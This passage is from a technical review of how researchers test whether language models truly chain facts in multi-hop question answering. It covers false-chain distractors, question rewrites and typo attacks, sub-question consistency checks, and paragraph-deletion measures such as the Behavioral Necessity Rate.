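A model that answers 4,500 in the hockey example scores zero on EM and F1, whether it completed both hops and overlooked only the word "home" or matched words without linking anything.

Tao and colleagues' results help to separate the two. The researchers kept at least one complete rival chain for every hop, so a two-hop question has at least three possible endpoints and a four-hop question has at least five. If the endpoints all differ, a model that guessed among them would answer at most 29% of the 73 questions correctly. The earlier models averaged 19.5%, no better than guessing. The newer models averaged 82.8%, so they must usually have used the relations that distinguish the chains.

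On the full set of 790 questions, between 64.3% and 69.5% of the newer models' wrong answers exactly matched the endpoint of a planted chain. This suggests that most errors came from choosing the wrong chain, but it does not prove it, because a model that lost track of the links and guessed a name of the right type would also often name a planted endpoint.

Choosing between a correct and a misleading passage is easy when only one fact is involved. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six older open models on single-hop questions, using true passages about the wrong year, place or entity, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 for a question about 2015. The models gave the misleading passage's answer in 29.3% of cases when they saw that passage alone, and in 0.9% when they also saw the correct one. The Maple Leaf Arena paragraph is misleading in much the same way, because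 it describes the wrong games.

False chains did far more damage than that, even though the gold paragraphs were always present. This may be because the models had to carry a condition through two hops, or because the context was longer. Wang and colleagues also counted only questions that a model could already answer from memory, and their passages name the year or place explicitly. In a separate test, the models identified only 62.4% of the misleading passages as about the wrong case.

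Written reasoning can show more directly where an answer went wrong. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people judge 2,598 responses from three open models to multi-hop questions with ordinary distractors. The judges found one of three faults in 313 responses: 190 addressed something other than the question, 87 established the correct answer but submitted a different one, and 36 stopped before establishing the answer.

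In another 199 wrong answers, the reasoning addressed the question and supported its conclusion. Chu and colleagues explain that such errors can arise when the reasoning relies on a claim the text does not support. A model would make this kind of error if it wrote that the Maineiacs played their home games at the Maple Leaf Arena, because the invented paragraph mentions only playoff games. If it wrote "playoff games" and went on to the capacity, it would be pursuing the wrong target. In both cases, the model would have completed two hops but missed one condition.

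## Experiments that rewrite the question

Some experiments rewrite the question and leave the text unchanged, unlike false chains, which change only the text. The rewritten question can keep the original answer, as in "What is the capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games?" It can also change the answer, for example by asking whether the arena seats more than 5,000 people.

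A model that only looks for a number near the word "seats" will often give the same answer however the question is reworded. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence that a model chains facts, unless its answers also change when the question's meaning changes.

### Misspelled keywords

A dependency parse can also help a program choose which words to misspell. *DPAEG* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses one to extract a question's keywords. It then generates typos of each keyword and similarly spelled words, and puts them into the question to make many altered versions. The method needs no knowledge of how the target system works.

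Xue and colleagues attacked two systems they call question-answering robots, Google Assistant and DrQA, and report a high success rate against both. DrQA is a research system that searches Wikipedia and returns a ranked list of candidate answers. Under attack, fewer of its top candidates were correct and the correct ones ranked lower, so a user who looked beyond the first answer would also have been worse off.

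People of different ages, genders and mother tongues understood most of the altered questions. However, a similarly spelled replacement may be a real word with another meaning. If "home games" became "dome games", a person would probably guess what the writer meant, but a system that took the words literally would answer a different question.

*From text to multimodal* (Yigit and Amasyali, 2024), a survey of attacks on question answering, groups DPAEG with methods that alter questions by fixed rules. DPAEG parses a question to find its important words, whereas Bhuiya and colleagues parse it to separate the words they can change from the main entity. DPAEG was not a test of multi-hop reasoning and did not isolate hops, so a wrong answer could come from either hop or from a search that found the wrong page.

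Newer systems still have trouble with damaged names. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) examined multi-hop questions containing speech-recognition errors. On HotpotQA, one system that alternates between searching and reasoning scored 63.8 F1 with clean text, 59.4 with US-accented speech and 52.3 with Nigerian-accented speech. Errors in entity names were the main cause of failure.

Typos in arbitrary words are a natural baseline for a keyword attack. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) describes one way to make them, which is to replace letters with their keyboard neighbours in 10% or 25% of a question's words. If such typos did as much damage as misspelled keywords, using a dependency parse to choose the words would add little.

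Correctly spelled rewrites can also disrupt a system that has to find its own source text. In *Out of Style* (2025), changing how formal a question sounded lowered the scores of nine models by 8% to 33% across four datasets. Larger models were not clearly more robust. On one dataset, Llama 3.1's score fell by 16.7% with 8 billion parameters and by 17.1% with 70 billion.

### Reordered hops in a knowledge graph

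Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, rewrote the hops themselves. They tested systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as labelled links between entities. Their main target, GNN-RAG, works in four stages:

1. It identifies the entities that the question names.
2. It retrieves a part of the graph around them.
3. A neural network passes information along the links in this part and ranks possible answers.
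4. A language model writes the final answer.

For the main attack, Llama 3.3 rewrote each question by reversing the order of the hops, adding a true condition on the intermediate entity, or using another name for that entity. Reversing the hops in the hockey question might give "The Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games in an arena. How many people can it seat?" A true condition would be that the arena is in Maine.

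Kumar and Mishra used a formal database query to check that each rewritten question had the same answers as the original. They also prohibited edits such as replacing "won" with "shortlisted for", which would add new answers. Bhuiya and colleagues looked for small changes of this kind because they wanted the answer to change.

On 3,531 questions that need two to four hops, GNN-RAG's EM fell from 52.9 to 0.68. To find the stage responsible, Kumar and Mishra also gave the neural network the rewritten question together with the part of the graph retrieved for the original question:

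| Question | Part of the graph | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 52.9 |
| Rewritten | Original | 52.76 |
| Rewritten | Retrieved again | 0.68 |

They attribute 52.08 of the 52.22 points lost to retrieval. For 74% of the questions, the newly retrieved part still contained the correct answer, but they argue that the path leading to it was usually missing.

The table has no row for the original questions with a newly retrieved part of the graph, and other results suggest GNN-RAG would have failed on those as well. When a rewrite failed the checks for fluency and similarity, Kumar and Mishra kept the original question, as they did for 13.4% of the set, or about 470 questions. At its normal rate, GNN-RAG should have answered about 250 of these correctly, but it answered only 24 questions correctly in the whole set.

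Much milder rewrites had the same effect. Switching between active and passive voice lowered EM to 0.51, and light rewording lowered it to 0.57. It is hard to see why changing a sentence's voice should lower EM as much as reversing its hops.

On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, GNN-RAG answered 95.88% of the unaltered three-hop questions correctly with the graph parts supplied with the dataset. When Kumar and Mishra retrieved new parts for the same questions, it answered about 28% correctly, or 31% if they also supplied the correct starting entities. Rewriting the hops then changed these scores by at most 0.6 points. Retrieving again therefore caused nearly all the loss of accuracy on MetaQA, and it may have done so in the main experiment too.

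The results with a fixed part of the graph are more informative. Rewriting the hops lowered the neural network's score by 0.14 points in the main experiment, 0.11 on two-hop film questions and 6.91 on three-hop ones. The network therefore handles the new wording well. It may follow the hops in whatever order they come, or it may make little use of the wording and select a likely answer from a small graph. These tests cannot distinguish these explanations, because the correct answer never changes.

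Most of the scores also combine the three kinds of rewrite. An exception is GMT-KBQA, which turns the question into a formal expression instead of retrieving a fixed part of the graph. Reordering the question lowered its EM from 36.9 to 31.9 on the longer questions and made almost no difference on a set of one- and two-hop questions. This small effect is the clearest evidence in the study on hop order.

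### Editing the reasoning steps

To test whether a model detects a change in meaning, researchers need altered questions with known new answers. *Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) generates them automatically by editing a list of reasoning steps instead of a syntax tree. One of its examples is "Kadeem Jack is a player in a league that started with how many teams?"

1. **Break.** A language model converts the question into steps: (1) the league that Kadeem Jack plays in; (2) the teams that #1 started with; (3) the number of #2. The symbol #1 stands for the result of the first step, which is the bridge entity.
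2. **Perturb.** A rule edits the list. Here it adds a fourth step, which checks whether #3 is higher than 2.
3. **Build.** A second language model turns the edited list into a question about whether the league started with more than two teams.
4. **Answer.** The program compares the original answer with 2. If the league started with eight teams, the new answer is "yes".

When an edit does not allow such a direct calculation, the program uses a separate reading model to answer the steps in turn, inserting each answer into the next step. It obtained 61.8% of its new HotpotQA answers this way.

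Three crowd workers judged each of 1,325 altered HotpotQA questions along with its answer. A majority approved 89% of the pairs, but the rate depended on the edit. The percentages below are for HotpotQA, while the examples come from all the datasets in the study.

| Edit | Example | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Add a yes/no comparison | "how many teams" becomes "more than two teams" | 98% |
| Change the last step | which gallery opened first becomes how many years apart they opened | 84.5% |
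| Replace "both" with "neither" | whether both plants include tree-like species becomes whether neither does | 97.6% |
| Reverse a comparison | "smaller" becomes "larger" | 88.5% |
| Remove a step | adults excluding seniors becomes all adults | 85.8% |

Geva and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-based reader on HotpotQA and tested it with only the two gold paragraphs, so distractors could not affect the result. Its F1 fell from 82.2 on the original questions to 49.9 on the altered ones.

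Faulty items explain little of this. The reader scored 58.1 on the items that the workers approved and 54.5 on an unchecked sample with the same mix of edits. It answered both the question and all its altered versions correctly for only 43.1% of the original questions, counting an F1 of at least 0.8 as correct.

Most of the average loss comes from the yes/no questions produced by adding a comparison or replacing "both" with "neither". The reader's score dropped by 80 to 90 points on these questions, which make up at least a third of the altered set. The fall therefore does not mean that the reader failed on every kind of change.

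The "neither" questions are the better evidence that the reader missed a change of meaning. The program creates an answer for them only if the original answer was "yes", so the new answer is always "no". A reader that scores close to zero has probably repeated its old "yes".

The added comparisons are harder to interpret because the generated wording can be odd. For example, the Kadeem Jack question begins with "If", like a conditional. The reader may not have treated such sentences as yes/no questions, since it answered "yes" or "no" at least 92% of the time when a different edit produced more natural yes/no questions.

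Training on HotpotQA seems to have contributed to the weakness. Without further training, UnifiedQA, a model trained on several question-answering datasets, scored 68.7 F1 on the original questions and only slightly lower, 65.2, on the altered ones. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, its score rose to 74.7 on the original questions but fell to 61.9 on the altered ones.

### Removing a step and retraining

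The HotpotQA reader still scored high on questions with a step removed, and UnifiedQA did at least as well on them as on the originals. But a model trained on DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a text, lost almost 50 points. Geva and colleagues suggest that the HotpotQA reader did better because some of HotpotQA's easier training questions have only one step.

Being able to answer a shortened question does not show that a model takes the same step when it answers the full one. The answer to a shortened question also has to satisfy fewer conditions, so the question may be easier.

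Retraining on altered questions raised the reader's F1 on the altered test set from 49.9 to 81.9 and left its score on the original questions almost unchanged, at 82.7. The reader may have learned to follow changes in the reasoning, or to recognize patterns in how the program alters questions.

Geva and colleagues checked this with altered DROP questions written by hand. For the model trained on DROP, retraining raised F1 from 54.8 to 66.5 on the program's own questions, but only from 60.4 to 61.1 on the handwritten ones. UnifiedQA did not improve on the handwritten questions. They did not run this test for HotpotQA, but the DROP result suggests that much of the gain was specific to the program's questions.

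### What a syntax tree and a list of steps can locate

The step format comes from *Break It Down* (2020), whose annotators saw the question but not the text that answers it. Their lists of steps therefore describe the reasoning a question calls for, even when the text allows a shortcut.

For the hockey question, such a list might be: (1) the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games; (2) the number of people that #1 can seat. It provides different information from a dependency parse:

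| To find | Dependency parse | List of steps |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier "home" | Labels it and links it to "games" | Leaves it inside the wording of step 1 |
| The bridge entity | Has no label for it | Marks it as #1 |
| The order of the hops | Does not give it | Gives it |
| A comparison or calculation | Shows the words but not the operation | Makes it a separate step |

A list of steps therefore works better for removing a hop or adding a comparison, while a parse works better for changing one condition within a hop. Bhuiya and colleagues combine the two by parsing sub-questions.

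Hasson and Berant (2021), in *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs*, turned lists of steps for answering a question into graphs. The nodes are the words of the question, and the links are logical relations between steps, not grammatical ones. Their graph parser scored 0.44, compared with 0.47 for a model that writes the steps as text, but it was 16 times faster. An attack could use such a graph to find which step a word belongs to, and a dependency parse to check whether the word is a modifier.

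Geva and colleagues checked the lists of steps in samples of their HotpotQA items and found that the lists were correct for 92.7% of the valid items and 82.9% of the invalid ones. In most invalid items, therefore, the fault arose later, when the program edited the steps, wrote the question or worked out the answer.

### Sentence pattern as a surface cue

Rewriting a sentence can change its grammatical pattern as well as its meaning, and a model may respond to the pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied associations between subject areas and sequences of word classes, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In one example, a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

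They trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 statements linking pairs of entities. Each type of relation, such as a place and its country, had its own sentence pattern. They then changed the words, the pattern or both. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters:

| Wording | Usual pattern for the relation | Pattern from another relation |
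|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84 | 50 |

Sentence pattern alone rarely produced the right answer. On random words arranged in the usual pattern, the largest model scored only 13%, and the two smaller models scored 24% and 22%. None of the three did better with the usual pattern than with one from another relation. Even these prompts contained an entity's name, which may account for some of the correct answers. The Paris example is an exception.

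The syntactic pattern had a large effect when the words made sense. With synonyms, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% when the pattern came from another relation. This shows that a model can learn to use syntax as a surface cue, although Shaib and colleagues designed the training data to make the cue unusually reliable.

The high score with antonyms is weaker evidence than it seems that syntax overrides meaning, because one of the antonym prompts describes two entities as lacking a "detachment", which is close to saying that they are connected.

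Evidence from models without this special training is less convincing. Shaib and colleagues called a pattern "in-domain" if the model had already answered correctly with it and "cross-domain" if it had not. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short messages, it scored 69% with synonyms in in-domain patterns and 36% with synonyms in cross-domain ones. Some drop would appear even without any link between syntax and subject, because a model that has failed with a pattern will often fail again when only synonyms change. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o results speculative because they do not know whether its training included the relevant data. They tested no reasoning models.

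These experiments did not use multi-hop questions, but they suggest another reason a reader might fail on an altered one. Adding a comparison to the Kadeem Jack question changes both the reasoning and the sentence pattern, so either change could cause a wrong answer. Replacing "home" with "playoff" in the hockey question keeps the sentence pattern. A useful test would give a model both versions of the hockey question with the same text, including the true and invented paragraphs. The expected answers would be 3,677 and 4,500, and a model could get both right only by luck or by taking account of the changed word.

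## Tests that remove a fact or ask each hop separately

A fall in accuracy under false chains shows that the questions have become harder, but not how a model reaches the answers it still gets right. One model could be unaffected by the Road Blaster paragraphs because it learned about Adam Dawes in training, while another could chain facts on every question but sometimes follow the wrong chain. To test single hops, researchers can ask the sub-questions separately and check whether a model that got the full question right can also answer each step. They can also remove the evidence for one hop and check whether the model still answers correctly.

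### Asking the sub-questions

Tang and colleagues built their set of 1,000 split questions to test whether fine-tuned readers can answer a question's steps as well as the whole question. They gave three readers each full question and, separately, its two sub-questions, all with the same ten paragraphs. Two of the readers, DFGN and CogQA, use graphs, and the third, DecompRC, splits questions into sub-questions itself.

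One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A reader model gave the right year, 1999, and also correctly answered the second sub-question, which names the movie as *End of Days*. But when the first sub-question asked for the movie, the model answered *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film in the context.

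The table shows the main combinations as percentages of the 1,000 questions, scored by exact match.

| Full question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

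Under exact match, readers missed at least one sub-question for 49.8% to 60.4% of the full questions they answered correctly. Exact match overstates these failures because it rejects answers such as "the company Mondelez International" for "Mondelez International, Inc." Tang and colleagues also used a looser rule, which accepts an answer with an F1 above 0.8, or above 0.6 if one answer contains the other. Under that rule, the share was 38% to 49%.

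They attribute the mismatches to word matching. The words near "1999" in the text resemble the second sub-question, so a reader can find the year without identifying the movie. Their counts also support this explanation. DFGN answered the first sub-question correctly for 56% of the full questions it got right and for 52% of those it got wrong. A reader that needed the bridge entity should do much better on the full question when it can find that entity. For the second sub-question, the figures are 70% and 20%, partly because it has the same answer as the full question. The other two readers show the same pattern. With the looser rule, the difference on the first sub-question grows to 7–11 points, which is still small.

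Unfamiliar wording probably explains some of the failures, because the readers were trained on long multi-hop questions. DFGN's F1 was 11 points lower on the second sub-question than on the full question, even though the sub-question needs only one hop.

Bhuiya and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-2-13B, which they had not fine-tuned on HotpotQA. It scored 74.3 F1 on the first sub-question, 69.3 on the second and only 42.7 on the full question. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.5. The model answered the full question and both sub-questions correctly in 41.4% of cases. In another 10.7%, it answered the full question correctly but missed a sub-question, and in 25% it answered both sub-questions correctly but missed the full question.

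The 10.7% is about a fifth of Llama-2-13B's correct answers, well below the fine-tuned readers' share. Some of the difference may come from the more lenient scoring. The 25% is far higher than the readers' 3% to 5%. Llama-2-13B seems to have used fewer shortcuts than the readers, but it had more trouble combining the steps.

### Why the answers may not match

A model that answers the full question but misses a sub-question may have taken a shortcut. It may also have memorized the final answer, misinterpreted a poorly worded sub-question, or used the evidence for the first hop without being able to name the bridge entity when asked.

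Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, found evidence of this last possibility. They took Tang and colleagues' questions and discarded every one that the models in their experiments could answer with a document missing. They then tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on the rest, with only the gold documents as context. In English, Gemma still missed a sub-question, usually the first, for 12% of the full questions it got right.

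They then erased parts of the text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Even when Gemma got the first sub-question wrong, the first-hop document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. Some effect was inevitable because the filter had kept only questions that seemed to need both documents. But the result shows that a model that fails to name the bridge entity hasn't necessarily ignored it.

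In the opposite case, a model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the full question wrong, which looks like a failure to combine facts. The second sub-question makes the task easier by naming the bridge entity. For example, a model asked how many people the Androscoggin Bank Colisée can seat does not have to work out which arena the question means.

The scoring can produce the same mismatch. If the reference is "1999" and the model gives a four-word answer that includes it, precision is 1/4, recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced) is 1, and F1 is 0.4, which Bhuiya and colleagues count as wrong. But long answers cannot explain most of Llama-2-13B's drop, because its recall also fell, from about 78% on the sub-questions to 51% on the full question.

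A model may also answer a sub-question correctly by luck. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore counts a failure to combine facts only if the model has answered paraphrases of each sub-question consistently. Without this check, the 25% may include questions where the model could not answer one hop reliably.

Some newer models also have trouble combining facts. Llama-2-13B failed 38% of the full questions for which it had answered both sub-questions correctly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured the same kind of failure on four other tasks and found lower rates in models that reason before answering. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it.

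### Deleting a supporting paragraph

Deletion tests leave the question unchanged, so they avoid the problem of badly worded sub-questions. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) used deletion to measure what they call disconnected reasoning, or DiRe. In their example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. A model that chains facts finds the year, 1947, and uses it to find India, while a model using disconnected reasoning picks India because it is the only country whose independence date appears in the context.

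Their test, for a question with two gold paragraphs, works as follows:

1. Remove the first gold paragraph and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that paragraph, remove the second, and do the same.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers.

If this answer is correct, the model can reach it without ever having both facts together. The part of the score that Trivedi and colleagues attribute to disconnected reasoning is the average over all questions of

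min(F1 with full context, F1 of the answer kept in step 3).

XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. The unexplained remainder was almost as large for an older and much weaker model, so most of XLNet's advantage over it did not require connecting facts. The researchers checked their test with a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. As expected for a model that cannot connect facts across paragraphs, it scored nearly the same on this test as on the ordinary questions.

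The test measures what a model can do with less evidence, which may differ from what it does with all the evidence. A person who knows when the Cold War began can answer the question without the first paragraph, but still has to connect two facts. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their method unfairly penalises a model for using such knowledge.

Bhuiya and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B questions from this test with the bridging paragraph removed. It scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on ordinary questions, and they conclude that large language models readily exploit shortcuts. The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores come from sets of different sizes, 5,000 and 4,174 examples. The 68.7 is also surprisingly high, since the same model scored only about 50 in their other tests of direct answering on HotpotQA. Compared with that score, the drop would be about 6 points instead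 of 24.5. Either way, the model kept well over half its score without a paragraph that the questions were meant to require.

The result extends beyond Llama-2-13B and HotpotQA. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) removed the first-hop document from MuSiQue questions and found that Flan-T5, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models did worse but still answered a relatively large share correctly.

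Memory is a likely reason. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, and the paper attributes most of this to what they already knew. The prompt affects how much of that knowledge appears. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) removed all the context from a version of HotpotQA. The model answered no questions correctly without a push to guess, but about two thirds when asked for its best guess.

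### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues brought deletion tests up to date with REALHOP. Their Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the share of hops whose evidence a model needs, among questions that it answers correctly with the full context. For *M* such questions,

BNR = (1/*M*) × the sum over these questions of (*f* / *h*),

where *h* is the number of hops whose evidence they remove, one at a time, and *f* is the number of removals after which the model answers incorrectly.

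Suppose a model answers the hockey question correctly with all ten paragraphs. It still answers 3,677 without the paragraph about the Maineiacs but fails without the one about the Colisée, so this question contributes 1/2. A three-hop question on which the model fails after two of the three removals contributes 2/3. A third question, which the model got wrong before any removal, does not count. The BNR is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 7/12, or 58.3%. Pooling the five removals would give 3/5, or 60%, because the longer question would have more weight.

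A model might also fail simply because text was removed, whatever that text said. As a control, Tao and colleagues removed a similar amount of text that was not evidence for the answer. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on five sets of questions, including two not yet described here. 2WikiMultiHopQA also draws on Wikipedia, and FalseCoTQA adds false chains to MuSiQue questions. The table gives averages for the three models, in percent.

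| Questions | BNR | Correct with full context | Correct after control deletion | Correct after removing one hop's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Bhuiya and colleagues' items | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The control deletion made little difference on most sets, so the losses in the last column come mainly from the missing evidence. The false chains in Bhuiya and colleagues' items stayed in place throughout, and the three models' rates on those items were similar, from 46.7% to 50.8%.

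The 48.9% for false-chain items and the 16.6% for HotpotQA come from separate samples of 300 questions, so the gap does not show that false chains made the models depend on the evidence three times as much. Tao and colleagues did not test the same questions with and without false chains. Bhuiya and colleagues' items include no comparison questions, and Tang and colleagues' annotators had already removed those that did not need several hops. The deletions may have differed too. For HotpotQA, Tao and colleagues removed only the sentences marked as evidence on one page, while for the false-chain items they describe the deleted unit as one official support, which may be a whole paragraph. Any of these differences could raise the BNR even if the false chains had no effect.

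### What a surviving answer can mean

For a two-hop question, a model that used only the last hop would have a BNR of 50%, because it would fail when the paragraph with the answer was removed but not when the other paragraph was. The 48.9% on Bhuiya and colleagues' items is therefore compatible with models that never needed the bridging paragraph, but also with models that needed both paragraphs for half the questions and neither for the rest. Separate results for each hop would distinguish these cases.

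The last-hop shortcut can't explain a figure as low as HotpotQA's 16.6%. The two removals together caused failures on about 33% of the questions, so at least two thirds of the correct answers survived whichever page lost its marked sentences. Even a model that relies on surface cues has to get the answer from somewhere, so most of these answers must have come from memory, unmarked text or the question itself.

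A model may need little evidence to answer a yes/no question. *SELD* (2026) describes a question about whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, answered "No" both with and without the sentence giving Lang's birthplace. Two people are usually born in different places, so "No" is a good guess even when the evidence is missing.

Models also tend to answer when they should decline. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 56.6% of multi-hop questions after one key fact was replaced with an irrelevant one. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) found that models solving language puzzles almost never declined when a necessary example was removed, even if they were instructed to. Tao and colleagues prompt the models to give only the answer and do not mention declining. Some of the answers that stay correct after a deletion are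 therefore probably lucky guesses, which lower the BNR.

False chains could have the opposite effect. If the paragraph about the Maineiacs' home games is missing from the hockey question, the only complete chain leads through the Maple Leaf Arena to 4,500. A model that would otherwise have answered 3,677, either from memory or because it was the only capacity in the text, may follow the false chain instead. BNR counts this as a failure, so adding false chains could raise BNR even if the model is no more likely to chain facts. Tao and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the design. Their control cannot rule it out, because removing an ordinary distractor leaves both chains complete.

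Such a change of answer would still show that the missing paragraph had helped the model to prefer the true chain, but not that the model had used the paragraph to find the bridge entity and then the capacity.

A better experiment would use the same questions with and without false chains. It could also include a condition proposed in *XHotpotQA* (2026), which compares a model's score with both gold paragraphs, with each one alone and with neither:

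gain = score with both − the highest of the other three scores.

The score with neither paragraph measures how well the model can answer from memory and other text. To test whether the false chain misleads the model, researchers could remove one of its paragraphs along with the true one. If the model then answered correctly again, the false chain would have caused the first failure.

### Questions rebuilt to need every hop

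The low BNR on MuSiQue is notable because Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed the dataset to prevent shortcuts. *MuSiQue* explains this aim with a calculation. If a model answers each hop correctly with probability *p*, it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability *p*ᵏ. If it can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*, the shortcut succeeds more often whenever *r* is greater than *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, chaining succeeds 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is the better strategy.

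To keep *r* low, they hid the bridge entity in each later sub-question and discarded the sub-question if a trained model could still answer it. Only 26.5% of these sub-questions passed. They also removed first sub-questions that the model could answer without any text, but did not apply this check to the later ones. They filtered with versions of Longformer, which were much smaller than the models of 2026. A newer model may recall the final fact without any text.

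Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names, so that models could not rely on memory, and added rival chains to prevent them from answering from surface cues. They also split some facts into two sentences that a model must combine. For example, instead of stating that the manuscript *Winter Letters* is displayed at Harbor Museum, the text may give the manuscript's number in an exhibition catalogue, E7, and state elsewhere that entry E7 is displayed at that museum. The plan for each question had to split at least half of the hops this way, including the last.

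Language models wrote the new sentences and inserted them into the original passages. After automated checks, two people reviewed 100 of the questions, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 98 and rejected two in which a pronoun referred to the wrong person or thing.

BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, averaged over the same three models. Their accuracy with the full context fell from a range of 86.1–88.7% to 68.5–83.5%. Among the questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, BNR still rose by 66.6 to 69.7 points, so the rise did not come from the loss of easy questions.

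Last-hop shortcuts provide a useful comparison here too. A model that needed only the final paragraph of a question with *N* hops would fail after one of *N* removals. The set has 430 two-hop, 244 three-hop and 116 four-hop questions, so its BNR would be

(430/2 + 244/3 + 116/4) / 790 = 41.2%.

The original questions are well below this, which again points to memory or duplicate evidence. The rebuilt questions are far above it.

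Some of the increase reflects greater sensitivity to any deletion. After the control deletion, 97% to 98% of correct answers stayed correct on the original questions, compared with 90% to 93% on the rebuilt ones. This effect is small compared with that of removing evidence, after which only about 6% stayed correct.

Tao and colleagues deleted the whole passage into which they had inserted a fact, and that passage could also contain part of a rival chain. Deleting it sometimes removed the rival along with the true fact and sometimes left the rival as the only complete chain. They also did not delete the halves of a split fact separately, so the high BNR does not show that models needed both sentences.

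A low BNR can mean that the deletion was incomplete. Tao and colleagues also tested 81 questions from FRAMES, which links each question to Wikipedia articles but does not mark the hops. In the original version, they removed only one quoted passage for each hop and left the rest of the article, which could repeat the same fact. BNR was about 7%. They then rebuilt the questions so that the invented fact appeared only where they had put it, and BNR rose to about 89%.

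### Difficulty and dependence on evidence

Tao and colleagues tested each change on 73 questions, and their results show why accuracy is a poor measure of dependence. These are the averages for the three newer models, in percent. The strict rivals must have their wrong relation at the hop they are meant to protect, while the looser ones can have it at a later hop.

| Version of the questions | Correct with full context | BNR |
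|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten, no rivals | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| Rewritten, looser rivals | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Rewritten, strict rivals | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Rewritten, both kinds of rival | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Rewriting the facts lowered accuracy by less than two points but more than doubled BNR. The questions became only slightly harder, but the models could no longer answer many of them without the evidence. Reporting only accuracy, as CRiT-QA did, would have missed almost all of this change. The most likely cause is that the invented names kept the models from answering from memory, although the rewriting also split some facts.

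Many answers still survived a deletion at this stage, and memory cannot explain why. If Harbor Museum, which displays *Winter Letters*, is the only museum that fits the question, a model can find it without knowing who wrote the manuscript. Adding either kind of rival raised BNR by another 27 to 29 points, probably in part because a second museum removed this shortcut. Some of the increase may also come from models following a rival chain once the true one was broken.

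Faulty wording or reference answers can also lower a model's accuracy, even when its reasoning is sound. Tao and colleagues removed seven of their original 80 questions for these faults. One asked for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. All nine models they tested named Mahmoud Mirza, who fits the description, but the reference answer was Ahmad Shah Qajar.

A high BNR means little if accuracy is low. A model that guessed at random among many names would rarely guess correctly twice, so nearly all its correct answers would seem to disappear when researchers removed a fact. On Tao and colleagues' long documents, the three models had BNRs of 96.5% to 98.1% but answered only 26.9% to 41.2% of the questions correctly. The 94.4% BNR on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions is stronger evidence of chaining because the models answered most of those questions correctly, far more than they could have by guessing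 among the endpoints.

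## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activity

Deletion tests such as BNR measure which paragraphs an answer depends on, not whether the model worked out the bridge entity. Researchers have looked for this intermediate answer in a model's written reasoning and in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a question. Written reasoning often names the bridge entity, but the model may have reached its answer another way. Internal activity is more direct evidence of how the model reached its answer, but most studies of it examine facts recalled from training, whereas a parse-based attack supplies the facts as text.

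### Missing, wrong and extra hops

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, annotated the written reasoning of six models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, and four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They collected 1,440 responses to 240 questions sampled from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and kept 1,080 responses after removing questions whose context lacked the answer.

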